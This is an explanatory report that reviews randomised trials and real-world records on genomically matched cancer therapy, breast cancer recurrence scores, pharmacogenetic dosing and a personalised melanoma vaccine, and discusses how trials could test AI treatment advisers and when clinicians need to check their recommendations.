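Patients in the SHIVA trial could switch to the other group's treatment when their cancer progressed, and 95 did. Researchers later compared how long each of them had gone without progression on the two treatments. A common definition of success is going more than 1.3 times as long on the second treatment as on the first. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients* reports that 37% of those who switched to a matched drug met this definition, as did 61% of those who switched from a matched drug to their doctor's choice. The 37% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that matching helped.

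Chance alone can produce many such successes. Suppose the two treatments work equally well, the risk of progression stays constant, and the lengths of a patient's two periods are unrelated. The probability that the second period lasts more than r times as long as the first is then

P = 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 1.3, this is 1 / 2.3, or 43%. The true figure may be lower, because a patient with a slow-growing cancer is likely to have two long periods.

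*SHIVA02 Trial* (Du Rusquec, Dupain and colleagues, 2026) used each patient as their own control, comparing the time without progression on standard treatment with the time without progression on a matched drug given afterwards. Of 263 patients enrolled, only 34 received a matched drug and could be included in the comparison. The second period was more than 1.3 times as long as the first in 32% of them. The researchers conclude that these patients benefited, but a drug no better than the standard treatment could produce the same figure. The median time without progression was 2.1 months on standard treatment and 2.0 months on matched drugs.

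### SAFIR02-Breast

*Genomics to select treatment for patients with metastatic breast cancer* (Andre, Filleron and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that enrolled 1,462 patients whose tumours did not have high levels of HER2. A national board reviewed their DNA results and chose a drug for those with a match. Patients first had chemotherapy, usually six to eight cycles. If it kept the cancer under control, they could enter the randomised part, in which 157 switched to the matched drug and 81 continued chemotherapy or stopped it when their doctor saw fit.

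The researchers planned to analyse all 238 patients together. In October 2020, a year after enrolment ended, they changed the plan to look first at patients whose matches were in the top two ESCAT tiers.

| Evidence for the match | Patients | Median time without progression, matched drug | Chemotherapy group | Hazard ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I or II | 115 | 9.1 months | 2.8 months | 0.41 (0.27–0.61) |
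| Below tier II | 123 | 2.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.15 (0.76–1.75) |
| All patients | 238 | 5.5 months | 2.9 months | 0.77 (0.56–1.06) |

The first range is a 90% interval and the others are 95% intervals. The difference between the tiers is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers chose how to group patients late in the trial, which can make results look better than they are, but they took the tiers from published work, which made it harder to pick a favourable grouping.

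Much of the benefit came from one drug, olaparib, in patients with *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* alterations. Without the 49 patients who had inherited mutations in these genes, the hazard ratio in the top tiers was 0.64 (range 0.39 to 1.06), so matched drugs may have had no benefit in this group. Matched drugs also did not clearly help patients in the top tiers live longer (hazard ratio 0.94).

The trial is less informative about the example patient's *PIK3CA* mutation than the table suggests. Patients with this mutation could receive alpelisib, which blocks the mutated protein, together with fulvestrant. The chemotherapy group in the alpelisib part of the trial went a median of 8 months without progression, compared with about 2 months for the chemotherapy groups in the olaparib and capivasertib parts. Andre and colleagues suggest that many patients in the 8-month group were receiving effective chemotherapy.

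### What clinicians gain by checking the tier

The results for the 123 patients whose matches ranked below tier II show why checking the tier is worthwhile. A board of specialists had chosen all their matches, yet these patients did no better on the matched drugs than on chemotherapy. Nineteen of the matches were in tier X, which is for findings that doctors should ignore. The board had little chance to avoid such matches, because ESMO published the scale in 2018, four years after enrolment began.

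A clinician can look up the tier of any match an AI system proposes. If clinicians in SAFIR02 had accepted only tier I and II matches, they would have rejected just over half of the board's choices, apparently without making their patients worse off. This check is also easier than most because the clinician doesn't need an independent opinion about the tumour. That could help a great deal, since cancer doctors in the ClinGeX study were usually wrong without AI.

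The clinician has to look up the tier for the combination of alteration, drug and cancer, because it depends on all three. In SAFIR02, a *PIK3CA* mutation matched to alpelisib was in the top two tiers, but the same mutation matched to capivasertib was not. An AI system that labelled the mutation "tier I" and then recommended capivasertib could have misled its user.

Rejecting every weaker match would also mean missing some treatments that work. SAFIR02 tested capivasertib without fulvestrant, and the drug was later approved in combination with it. The trial also can't rule out a modest benefit below tier II, where the hazard ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.76. A low tier is therefore a good reason to prefer a clinical trial or a proven treatment, but it doesn't prove that the drug will fail.

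### ROME

The largest of the three trials screened 1,794 Italian patients with advanced solid tumours who had already had one or two treatments. Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues (2025), in *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*, report that 897 had a potentially actionable alteration and their cases went to a central board. The board proposed 425 patients for the trial, but 25 of them became too ill, and the other 400 entered the randomised comparison.

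| | Matched treatment (200 patients) | Standard treatment (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank substantially or disappeared | 17.5% | 10% |
| Median time without progression | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| Alive without progression at 12 months | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Median survival | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Alive at 12 months | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| Severe side effects | 40% | 52.5% |

The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.66 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.82). The median time to progression or death differed by only three weeks because most patients in both groups progressed quickly. Matching helped a minority for much longer, and after a year about 14 more patients in every 100 were alive without progression with matching than without it.

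Survival did not clearly differ between the groups (hazard ratio 0.92, plausible range 0.72 to 1.19). About 105 of the 200 patients in the standard group switched to matched treatment after their cancer progressed. Many of those who did not switch had deteriorated too fast or died first. The switching may have hidden a survival benefit, or matched treatment may delay progression without extending life. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right.

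ROME excluded patients with a well-established target and an approved drug for it, such as those with *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, so its results probably understate how much profiling can help patients in general. But the local doctors who judged the scans knew which treatment each patient was taking, so they might have been slower to record progression in patients on matched drugs.

The result may not apply to every cancer. Among the 40 breast cancer patients, tumours responded in 4 of the 20 patients on matched treatment and 7 of the 20 on standard treatment. The groups were too small to show that matching was worse, but these results give the example patient's oncologist little reason to expect the average benefit.

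Oncologists can also check whether the alteration appears in both the tissue and blood samples. Botticelli, Cremolini and colleagues, in *The Impact of Concordance between Liquid and Tissue Biopsy for Actionable Mutations*, found it in both for 197 of the 400 patients. Among them, those on matched treatment went about 4.9 months without progression, compared with 2.8 months for those on standard treatment. When the alteration appeared only in the blood sample, patients on matched treatment went about 2.1 months without progression. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, so it needs confirming.

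### What the ROME board rejected

ROME's board kept unusually detailed records of how experts filter genomic findings. *The role of the molecular tumor board* (Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues, 2026) reviews the board's 127 meetings, nearly all of them on video. It reports 547 reasons for turning down 472 patients, some of whom were turned down for more than one reason.

| Reason for rejection | Times recorded |
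|---|---|
| Rare alteration, or no evidence that it matters in this cancer | 88 |
| Published evidence that the drug doesn't work in this situation | 81 |
| No alteration that a drug could target | 80 |
| Too few DNA reads carried the alteration | 60 |
| Drug not available in the trial | 54 |
| Another alteration would make the tumour resistant | 44 |
| Patient could get the drug outside the trial | 43 |
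| Cancer had already progressed on a drug for the same target | 28 |
| Other reasons, such as worsening health | 69 |

A steering committee had already selected these patients because they seemed to have a usable alteration. Software that only looked up gene–drug pairs might therefore have recommended a drug for many of them. The board often rejected a match because of something else in the profile, such as a *KRAS* mutation in a patient who might otherwise have received a *PIK3CA* drug. Other decisions depended on information outside the genome, such as which drugs the patient had already taken.

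Among the 400 patients who entered the randomised comparison, 202 had more than one potential target. The board most often chose between them by the strength of the published evidence (50 cases). In 30 cases, the alterations affected the same pathway or pointed to the same treatment. The patient's other illnesses or past side effects decided the choice in only two cases, partly because the trial had already excluded patients with serious uncontrolled conditions. However, the board avoided drugs that target *PIK3CA* in people who already had high blood sugar, a rule that would have applied to the example patient.

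The record doesn't show whether the board was right, because the patients it rejected never entered the randomised comparison. SAFIR02 is better evidence for filtering, because it included patients whose matches a stricter board would have rejected. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that ROME supports the value of boards only indirectly. They also report that treating doctors accepted the board's proposal for every patient in the matched group, so the trial provides no evidence about doctors overriding the board.

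### Do boards choose better than algorithms?

SHIVA, which used fixed rules to choose treatments, found no benefit, while ROME, in which a board of experts chose them, did. The trials differed in many other ways, so we can't conclude from these results that experts choose better than algorithms.

| | SHIVA | SAFIR02-Breast | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 2012–2014 | 2014–2019 | 2020–2023 |
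| Patients | Standard treatment had failed | Chemotherapy was controlling the cancer | One or two earlier treatments |
| Genes tested for mutations | 76 | 50, later 65 | 324 |
| Main method of matching | Fixed rules | Board | Board |
| Immunotherapy among the matched drugs | No | No | Yes |
| Hazard ratio for progression or death | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The choice of drugs available may explain much of the difference between ROME and SHIVA. ROME's board recommended immunotherapy, alone or with a targeted drug, for 179 of the 400 patients. Many of them had tumours with a large number of mutations, which can be easier for the immune system to recognise. SHIVA did not offer immunotherapy, so even an excellent board could not have recommended it.

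Chance could also explain the difference between the SHIVA and ROME results. SHIVA's hazard ratio was 1.33 times ROME's (0.88 / 0.66), but the plausible range for this figure is about 0.9 to 1.9, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

Servant and colleagues report that biologists, bioinformaticians and oncologists met weekly during SHIVA to decide on the best therapy for each patient, so the trial did not test an algorithm alone. SAFIR02 relied on a board, yet matched drugs brought no clear benefit across its patients as a whole.

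Results from other trials are mixed too. Du Rusquec and colleagues count two more randomised trials, NCI-MPACT and IMPACT2, as negative. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Molecular guided therapy improves survival in unfavorable cancer of unknown primary* describes a trial in which patients on profile-guided treatment went longer without progression than those on platinum chemotherapy. To find out whether boards choose better than algorithms, researchers would have to randomly assign similar patients to one or the other and have both choose from the same list of drugs.

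### Trials of treatment chosen by AI

None of the trials described here randomly assigned patients to either a drug chosen by AI or one chosen by a clinician. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor and colleagues used an AI system at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to read scan reports and identify patients whose cancer had progressed and who would probably need a new treatment. For patients in the intervention group, the researchers then emailed the oncologist a list of clinical trials that matched the tumour's DNA.

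*From matching to facilitation* reports that, among 20,707 patients, those whose oncologists received emails listing trials were no more likely to join one than other patients. AI chose when to send the list, but the oncologist still chose the treatment, and the main outcome was enrolment, not health. The result is still a warning, because patients can't benefit from a well-matched drug they never receive.

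Researchers have also tried AI matching on data from completed trials. The review *Engineering strategies to address immune and delivery barriers in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes an analysis of 343 people from a trial of two chemotherapy treatments. Based on their gene-activity patterns, 164 were classified as matched to the treatment they had received, and these patients went longer without their cancer returning. According to the review, this evidence is retrospective and does not show that doctors should assign treatment this way.

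### Separating the profile, the AI and the clinician

A trial that compared AI-guided treatment with standard care could show that the combination of profile, AI and clinician's review works, but not which of them was responsible. Separating their effects would take four groups. Laboratories would sequence every patient's tumour, and patients would be randomly assigned to groups that differed in who used the results.

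| Group | How the drug is chosen |
|---|---|
| Standard care | The doctor chooses without seeing the profile |
| Experts | A board chooses from the profile without AI |
| AI | The patient gets the AI's choice unless it breaks a safety rule set in advance |
| AI with review | Clinicians see the AI's choice and can override it |

Comparing the experts with standard care would show how much patients benefit when experts use the profile to choose treatment. Comparing AI with review to the experts would show what the AI adds, and comparing AI with review to AI alone would show what the clinicians add. The trial would have to exclude patients with a well-established match, as ROME did, because withholding a proven drug from the standard group would be unethical.

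Such a trial would need to be large, because many patients would get the same drug whoever chose it. Suppose clinicians override the AI for 30% of patients, and their choice raises those patients' one-year survival from 50% to 64%. Across all patients, survival improves by only 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 percentage points. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability would take about 4,400 patients across those two groups alone.

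Researchers could answer this part of the question with fewer patients by randomising only when the clinician and the AI disagree. Both would make a recommendation for every patient, and when the two differed, researchers would randomly select which one to follow. The trial would then need about 400 disagreements. If the clinician and the AI disagreed on 30% of patients, researchers would need to profile about 1,333 patients (400 / 0.3).

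This design would leave out some of the clinicians' most useful corrections. If the AI recommended a *PIK3CA* drug for the example patient and her diabetes was badly controlled, her oncologist could not ethically let chance decide her treatment. The researchers would have to record such cases separately and ask independent experts whether the clinician was right to intervene. Otherwise, the trial would underestimate the value of review.

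Several problems in the earlier trials are avoidable. Specialists who don't know which treatment a patient received could judge the scans. Researchers could also keep the profiles in the standard group sealed until the cancer progresses. This may reduce dropout, as du Rusquec and colleagues suggest that patients in NCI-MPACT's standard group may have left to get targeted drugs elsewhere. They also note that fixed algorithms soon go out of date, so researchers would need to decide in advance when to update the AI and record which version advised each patient.

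The same approach could test whether a whole genome is more useful than a panel. Laboratories would sequence every patient's whole genome, but for half of the patients, the AI and the clinicians would receive data on only the genes in a standard panel.

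## Randomised trials of algorithms that clinicians follow without checking each result

Doctors already act on some molecular algorithms without checking the result for each patient. In early breast cancer, scores based on gene activity help them decide who should have chemotherapy. Clinicians in seven European countries have used a table of genetic rules to choose drugs and doses. Software has a larger role in a new melanoma vaccine, not yet on sale, because it chooses the vaccine's contents for each patient. Researchers have tested all three in large trials. Testing the whole system thoroughly, instead of checking every recommendation, is another way to protect patients.

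### The formula behind a breast cancer score

After surgery for early breast cancer, many women take hormone treatment to keep the cancer from returning. Chemotherapy can lower the risk further, but most of those who have it may not need it. Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes in the removed tumour, five of which serve only as a reference, and turns the results into a recurrence score from 0 to 100. The example patient's cancer has already spread, so the score would no longer help her.

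Each gene gets a value from 0 to 15, where one extra unit means about twice as much RNA. Software combines most of the genes into groups, then calculates

U = 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × *CD68* − 0.08 × *GSTM1* − 0.07 × *BAG1*

recurrence score = 20 × (U − 6.7)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 100 count as 100. The HER2 group counts as at least 8, and the proliferation group as at least 6.5.

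Suppose a tumour has group values of 9, 10, 6.5 and 8, in the order of the formula, and the last three genes have values of 8, 6 and 7. Then

U = 4.23 − 3.40 + 6.76 + 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.48 − 0.49 = 7.82

and the score is 20 × 1.12, or about 22. If the proliferation group were 7 instead of 6.5, which means about 40% more RNA from those genes, the score would be 33. Doctors usually recommend chemotherapy at 33, but not at 22 if the woman is over 50.

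The formula is easy to read, and its largest weight makes sense because fast-dividing tumours are more likely to return. But a doctor can't use it to check a patient's score. *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer recurrence score resists inter-assay reproducibility* (Schildgen, Warm and colleagues, 2019) notes that the medical report gives values for only three of the 21 genes. Researchers at a hospital in Cologne built their own version of the test and tried it on tumours from 32 patients. Their scores did not correlate with the official ones. They also sent two tumours back to the company disguised as new samples. The company reported the same scores as before, 4 and 28, while the hospital's version gave 81 and 76.

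We can't conclude much from this about the accuracy of Oncotype DX, because the hospital's version was probably the weaker test. It found oestrogen receptor RNA in only 72% of the tumours, although staining had shown the receptor in all of them. But the study does show how little an outsider can verify. Schildgen and colleagues never found a publication that explained how the developers had derived the formula. They also noticed a mistake in the printed scaling rule, which set the score to 0 only when U was below 0, even though any U below 6.7 makes the score negative.

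Clinicians can compare the report's three values, for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, with the measurements a pathologist has normally already made. A clear mismatch could reveal that the laboratory had mixed up two samples.

### Three trials of breast cancer scores

Doctors trust the 21-gene score mainly because of TAILORx, a trial of 10,273 women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. In *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray and colleagues, 2018), researchers assigned women with scores up to 10 to hormone treatment alone, and women with scores of 26 or more to hormone treatment and chemotherapy. They randomly assigned the 6,711 women with scores in between to one of these two treatments. After nine years, 83.3% of the randomised women on hormone treatment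 alone were alive without invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy.

The hazard ratio was 1.08, with a plausible range from 0.94 to 1.24. This was reassuring because the whole range was below 1.32, the value the researchers had decided in advance would be unacceptable. The result was somewhat less clear because 18.4% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not have it. When the researchers grouped women by the treatment they actually received, the hazard ratio was 1.14 and the top of its range was 1.31, just below the limit.

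Chemotherapy did seem to help some women aged 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25. Taking this into account, about 70% of women like those in the trial could skip chemotherapy, according to the US National Cancer Institute.

TAILORx did not test whether women with scores of 26 or more need chemotherapy, because the researchers assigned all of them to receive it. The evidence that they need it comes from earlier studies. Within the randomised range, women with higher scores had more distant recurrences, but chemotherapy did not clearly help them more, so the score was prognostic but not clearly predictive. Schildgen and colleagues also object that the trial had no group treated without the test. About three-quarters of the randomised women already had a low clinical risk, based on the size and grade of their tumours, and some doctors might have spared them chemotherapy anyway.

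The European MINDACT trial compared a genetic test with clinical assessment more directly. Researchers gave each of 6,693 women two risk ratings, one from a gene-activity test called MammaPrint and one from ordinary clinical facts (*70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*, Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021). If both ratings were high, the woman had chemotherapy, and if both were low, she did not. If they disagreed, she was randomly assigned to follow one of them. Researchers could use the same design to compare an AI system with clinicians, although MINDACT used a clinical formula instead of a doctor's judgement.

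The most important group was the 1,497 women with a high clinical risk but a low genetic risk. The researchers wanted to be confident that at least 92% of those who skipped chemotherapy would be alive without distant metastases after five years. The result met this criterion, because the figure was 95.1% and its whole plausible range, from 93.1% to 96.6%, was above 92%.

At eight years, however, 92.0% of women assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant metastases, compared with 89.4% of those assigned to skip it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer, nearly all of the apparent benefit was in those aged 50 or younger (93.6% compared with 88.6%). For older women, the figures were 90.2% and 90.0%. A test can therefore meet its target even though some of the women who follow it do worse.

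Chemotherapy may help younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, which gentler drugs can also do. OPTIMA, a trial that reported in May 2026, gave those drugs to premenopausal women. The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) describes 4,429 participants aged 40 or over, most of them at higher risk than the women in TAILORx. Half were assigned to chemotherapy and hormone treatment. The rest were assigned to hormone treatment, and a 50-gene test called Prosigna determined whether they also had chemotherapy.

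Prosigna also uses a weighted sum. *Sample Preparation Approach Influences PAM50 Risk of Recurrence Score* describes a research version that combines the tumour's size, how fast its cells divide and how closely it resembles each of four subtypes. That version automatically classes as high-risk anyone with cancer in four or more lymph nodes, but OPTIMA used the same cut-off for everyone, including people with up to nine affected nodes.

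About 68% of participants had a low score. According to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy*, the researchers had agreed with patients and clinicians to accept a difference of up to 3 percentage points. The difference in the low-score group was 1.2 points.

| | TAILORx | MINDACT | OPTIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in this comparison | Scores of 11 to 25 | High clinical risk, low genetic risk | Low scores |
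| Outcome | Alive without invasive cancer | Alive without distant metastases | Free of invasive breast cancer |
| Time | 9 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| With chemotherapy | 84.3% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Without chemotherapy | 83.3% | 89.4% | 93.6% |

Half of the people in OPTIMA had been followed for less than four years. Rob Stein, who presented the results, says that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears in the first five years, but the difference in MINDACT grew from 1.5 percentage points at five years to 2.6 at eight. OPTIMA's results for people with four to nine affected nodes are also imprecise (hazard ratio 1.19, plausible range 0.62 to 2.29).

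Doctors learned whether a woman with a score of 22 can safely skip chemotherapy by following thousands of women for years. They did not need to read the formula to learn this, and they could not have worked it out from knowing that proliferation has a weight of 1.04.

### Dosing rules that anyone can look up

*A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions* (Swen, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2023) tested patients for 50 inherited variants in 12 genes that affect drug response. A published Dutch guideline lists which results call for a change of dose or drug. If the example patient later needed the chemotherapy drug capecitabine, a pharmacist could look up her *DPYD* result and see within a minute whether she should start on a lower dose.

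The trial, PREPARE, enrolled 6,944 patients who were starting a drug that the guideline covers. Clinicians in each country used genetic results to guide treatment for 19 months and gave standard care for another 19 months, in random order. Doctors and pharmacists could ignore the guideline. This table shows how many patients had a clinically relevant drug reaction within 12 weeks. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

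| Guideline's advice on the new drug | Genetic results used | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dose or drug | 152 of 725 (21.0%) | 231 of 833 (27.7%) |
| No change | 476 of 2,198 (21.7%) | 703 of 2,437 (28.8%) |
| All patients | 628 of 2,923 (21.5%) | 934 of 3,270 (28.6%) |

Swen and colleagues conclude that guided treatment cut drug reactions by 30%, but reactions fell just as much among patients whose treatment the guideline left unchanged. If the guideline had prevented the reactions, most of the benefit should have been in the patients whose dose or drug it changed.

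Other factors probably explain at least part of the drop. Everyone knew which patients were getting guided treatment, and a patient who carries a card with their genetic results may be less likely to blame a new drug for a headache. The two 19-month periods may have differed in other ways, and with only seven countries, randomisation may not have balanced those differences. Some patients may also have benefited because their results affected another drug they took.

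PREPARE is therefore better evidence for the whole programme than for the dosing rules. Trials of single genes and drugs support some of the rules more directly. A clinician can check that a pharmacist has applied the table correctly, but this doesn't show that applying it helps the patient.

### A vaccine with targets chosen by software

Moderna and Merck make their cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, separately for each patient. Laboratories sequence a tumour sample to find its mutations. The companies then make a strand of messenger RNA with instructions for up to 34 neoantigens, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*. A neoantigen is a piece of mutated protein that the immune system can recognise as foreign. The patient's cells make these pieces, which trains immune cells to attack tumour cells that carry them.

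Many mutations make poor targets because cells display only some protein fragments on their surface. Which fragments they display depends on the person's HLA proteins, which vary widely between people. Software for choosing neoantigens typically starts with mutations found in the tumour but not in the blood. It then checks RNA to see whether the tumour uses the mutated gene, predicts how well each fragment will bind to the patient's HLA proteins, and ranks the fragments.

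An oncologist could compare the chosen mutations with the sequencing report, but has no practical way to tell whether the twelfth fragment should have been included. Manufacturers of such products normally test each batch for sterility and purity and confirm that it contains the intended sequence. These tests can detect a contaminated vial or one made for another patient, but not a poor choice of targets.

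The companies reported detailed results from their large melanoma trial in October 2026. RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Caner Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,137 patients at high risk of recurrence after surgeons had removed all of their melanoma. Two-thirds received the vaccine with pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, and the others received pembrolizumab with a placebo. The trial was double-blind, according to its title in OncLive (2026).

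Patients who received the vaccine had a 42% lower risk of recurrence or death. After two years, 82.2% of them were alive without recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those who didn't receive it, a difference of about one patient for every eight vaccinated. The risk of distant spread or death was 38% lower. The researchers are still studying whether the vaccine helps patients live longer. Merck and Moderna are preparing to apply for US approval and expect to launch the vaccine in 2027, according to KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*.

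The trial compared the vaccine with no vaccine, so it can't show how much the choice of targets contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare vaccines designed by the algorithm with vaccines designed another way, such as by selecting each patient's mutations at random. Patients have little reason to wait for that trial if the company keeps using the method it tested.

The vaccine can also tolerate many bad choices. Suppose each target has only a 10% chance of provoking a useful immune response, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of the 34 works is

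1 − 0.9³⁴ = 97%

An AI system that recommends one drug has no such margin, because a single wrong match can leave the patient without effective treatment.

### When can a trial replace checking each case?

Two women of 60 both have a recurrence score of 18 and no cancer in their lymph nodes. In TAILORx, women like them did about equally well with and without chemotherapy. If their oncologist knows nothing else that affects the choice, he or she has no good reason to give chemotherapy to only one of them.

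Overriding a well-tested algorithm on a hunch usually makes decisions worse. If an algorithm that chooses between two options is right for 90% of patients, a clinician who reverses 5% of its recommendations at random lowers the share of right decisions to 86%.

The clinician still has to check whether the trial's result applies to the patient. A doctor who knew only TAILORx's overall result might wrongly tell a 45-year-old with a score of 22 that chemotherapy could not help her. But this check depends on her age, lymph nodes and earlier treatment, which oncologists understand much better than the weights of 16 genes.

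Trials can also miss small groups for whom the algorithm is wrong. Suppose 1% of the women randomised in TAILORx, about 67, had an alteration that made chemotherapy more useful. Even if chemotherapy prevented 20 recurrences per 100 of these women, the overall result would have changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Clinicians checking each case would not have helped these women either, unless someone already knew about the alteration.

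A good trial can justify following an algorithm without checking each result. Publishing the formula and the data is still worthwhile, because outsiders exposed the errors in Duke University's gene-activity signatures by reanalysing the data.

### Could a genome-wide adviser qualify?

The breast cancer trials worked because the formula stayed the same, the question was narrow and applied to thousands of similar patients, and researchers could measure the outcome. Some of these conditions would be much harder to meet in a trial of an AI system that reads a whole genome and can recommend any cancer drug.

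Measuring the outcome is the easiest part. Half of the patients on standard treatment in the ROME trial had died or had their cancer progress within 2.8 months, whereas researchers studying early breast cancer have to wait years for enough recurrences.

Keeping the system fixed during a trial is harder. TAILORx enrolled its first patient in April 2006 and published its main results in June 2018. The score it tested was still useful because doctors still had to decide who needed chemotherapy. A treatment adviser left unchanged for even two years could miss important new drugs, as capivasertib once was. If the developer updates the adviser, the trial's result applies to an older version.

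PREPARE's researchers could change the panel during the trial because adding a rule for one gene does not change the rules for the others. But retraining a language model can change its answer to any question. Developers could partly address this by running each new version on stored cases and comparing its recommendations with those of the tested version. If 2% of recommendations changed, and each change lowered the patient's chance of surviving a year by 20 percentage points, one-year survival across all patients would fall by only 0.4 points.

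Small changes add up, though. If each monthly update changed a random 2% of recommendations and none changed back, then after three years the share that differed from the tested version would be

1 − 0.98³⁶ = 52%

Developers should therefore always compare a new version with the one in the trial, not with last month's.

The range of recommendations to be tested is a bigger obstacle. TAILORx used data from 6,711 women to answer one yes-or-no question. If an AI adviser made 500 kinds of recommendation, a trial of the same size would have about 13 patients for each, far too few to show which ones worked.

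Nearly every patient in the melanoma vaccine trial received a different product, but the trial still gave a clear answer because it tested the procedure for making the vaccine. Researchers could test a procedure for choosing drugs in the same way. But the patients in the vaccine trial all had melanoma, and their vaccines worked by the same mechanism. An adviser would recommend drugs that work in different ways and have different side effects, so the average result could be good even if a group of the recommendations were bad. Something like this happened in SAFIR02, where the board's well-supported matches delayed progression but the rest had no clear benefit.

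A trial could show that patients do better on average when doctors follow the adviser. That would be valuable, but it would not justify following every recommendation without checking it, especially for rare alterations.

A more promising approach is to test separately the parts of the adviser that answer common questions, such as whether to give platinum chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Clinicians could then follow those parts much as they follow a recurrence score, but they would still need to review recommendations for patients as unusual as the woman with breast cancer. The developer would have to list the tested uses in advance, because the AI system could also be wrong about which of its answers need no checking.

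## Patient outcomes where whole-genome sequencing and AI matching are in use

Some hospitals already sequence whole genomes in ordinary care, and some doctors use software to match drugs to the results. Their records show how many patients get a matched drug and how long those patients live. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the drug, the sequencing or the software made any difference.

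### Who got treated in Amsterdam

Van Putten and colleagues report several percentages for the Netherlands Cancer Institute, each based on a different group of patients. They had 888 tissue samples suitable for sequencing, which they call 888 patients in the abstract. They could link the results to medical records for 723 patients.

| Result | Patients it is based on |
|---|---|
| 73% had an actionable marker | 527 of 723 |
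| 27% had a marker for a reimbursed treatment | 159 of 588 |
| 40% of these started such a treatment | 63 of 159 |
| 63% had a marker for an experimental treatment | 373 of 588 |
| 19% of these started such a treatment | 71 of 373 |

The 588 are patients whose cancer type was already known and who were still alive and in the hospital's care when the report arrived. At most 134 of them (23%) started a treatment counted in the table. Of the 63 who started a reimbursed treatment, 21 had lung cancer and changed drugs because sequencing suggested their tumours had become resistant.

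*Author Correction* (Van Putten, Snaebjornsson and colleagues, 2026) later changed three patient counts in a diagram, including the number of patients without an actionable marker, which went from 203 to 196. It did not change any survival result.

The hospital also ran CUPPA, the algorithm that predicts where a cancer began, on every patient. Among the 600 patients with a known cancer type, it helped doctors refine the diagnosis for 20 and overturn it for six, which affected treatment for 14 of the 26. The study doesn't show whether those 14 did better as a result.

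### Did the matched drugs help patients live longer?

Among patients with an actionable marker, those who received marker-informed treatment lived a median of 405 days after the report, compared with 309 days for those who did not. The hazard ratio was 0.78 (plausible range 0.63 to 0.96).

The 96-day difference isn't evidence that sequencing helped, because the hospital had sequenced everyone in both groups. To measure the effect of whole-genome sequencing, researchers would need a comparison group of similar patients who had only a panel. The effect might be small, since a large panel would have found actionable markers in nearly as many of the Amsterdam patients.

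It is also weak evidence that the drugs helped. The researchers did not adjust for how fit the patients were, and some markers may predict longer survival on any treatment. They also had no information on treatment outside the hospital for about 20% of patients, so some of the "untreated" patients may have had a matched drug elsewhere, which could have hidden a benefit.

Splitting up the comparison group makes the result look less impressive.

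| Treatment after the report | Median survival | Marker-informed treatment compared with this group |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-informed | 405 days | |
| Other drug treatment | About 365 days | No clear difference |
| No drug treatment | 146 days | Hazard ratio 0.60 |

Many patients who had no drug treatment were probably too ill for it. Patients on other drugs are a fairer comparison because they too were well enough to start treatment. They lived nearly as long as those on marker-informed treatment.

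The most promising result is for patients who had no drug treatment before sequencing. More than half of those who then had marker-informed treatment were alive after four years, while median survival on other drugs was 427 days (hazard ratio 0.52, plausible range 0.29 to 0.92). Van Putten and colleagues suggest that hospitals should sequence earlier. They may be right, but the two groups could have had different cancers, and patients who had already had drug treatment showed no such advantage.

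### How a useless drug can seem to extend life

Suppose 100 patients have a marker for a drug that does nothing, and the drug takes two months to arrive after the report. Twenty patients die after one month. Of the other 80, half live for 8 months and half for 16. Doctors toss a coin to decide which of the 80 get the drug.

| Survival after the report | Got the drug | Did not get it |
|---|---|---|
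| 1 month | 0 patients | 20 patients |
| 8 months | 20 patients | 20 patients |
| 16 months | 20 patients | 20 patients |
| Average | 12.0 months | 8.3 months |

The drug appears to add 3.7 months, but the comparison has immortal-time bias. Anyone who died in the first two months would have counted as untreated, so the treated group could have no deaths in that period. This differs from confounding by indication, since the doctors in this example did not choose fitter patients for the drug.

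One way researchers can reduce the bias is with a landmark analysis, which measures survival from a later point, here two months, and leaves out everyone who has died by then. It compares the 40 patients who have started the drug by that point with the 40 who haven't, and both groups live for an average of 12 months. However, anyone who starts the drug after two months still counts as untreated.

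A time-dependent analysis counts each patient as untreated until the day the drug starts. In the simple comparison, the treated group had 40 deaths in 480 months of life and the untreated group had 60 in 500, or 8.3 and 12 deaths per 100 months. But the treated patients each spent their first two months waiting for the drug, which accounts for 80 of their 480 months. Counting those 80 months as untreated gives 40 deaths in 400 months and 60 in 580, or 10 and 10.3 per 100. The usual statistical models also compare patients at the same length of time after the report, which removes the remaining difference.

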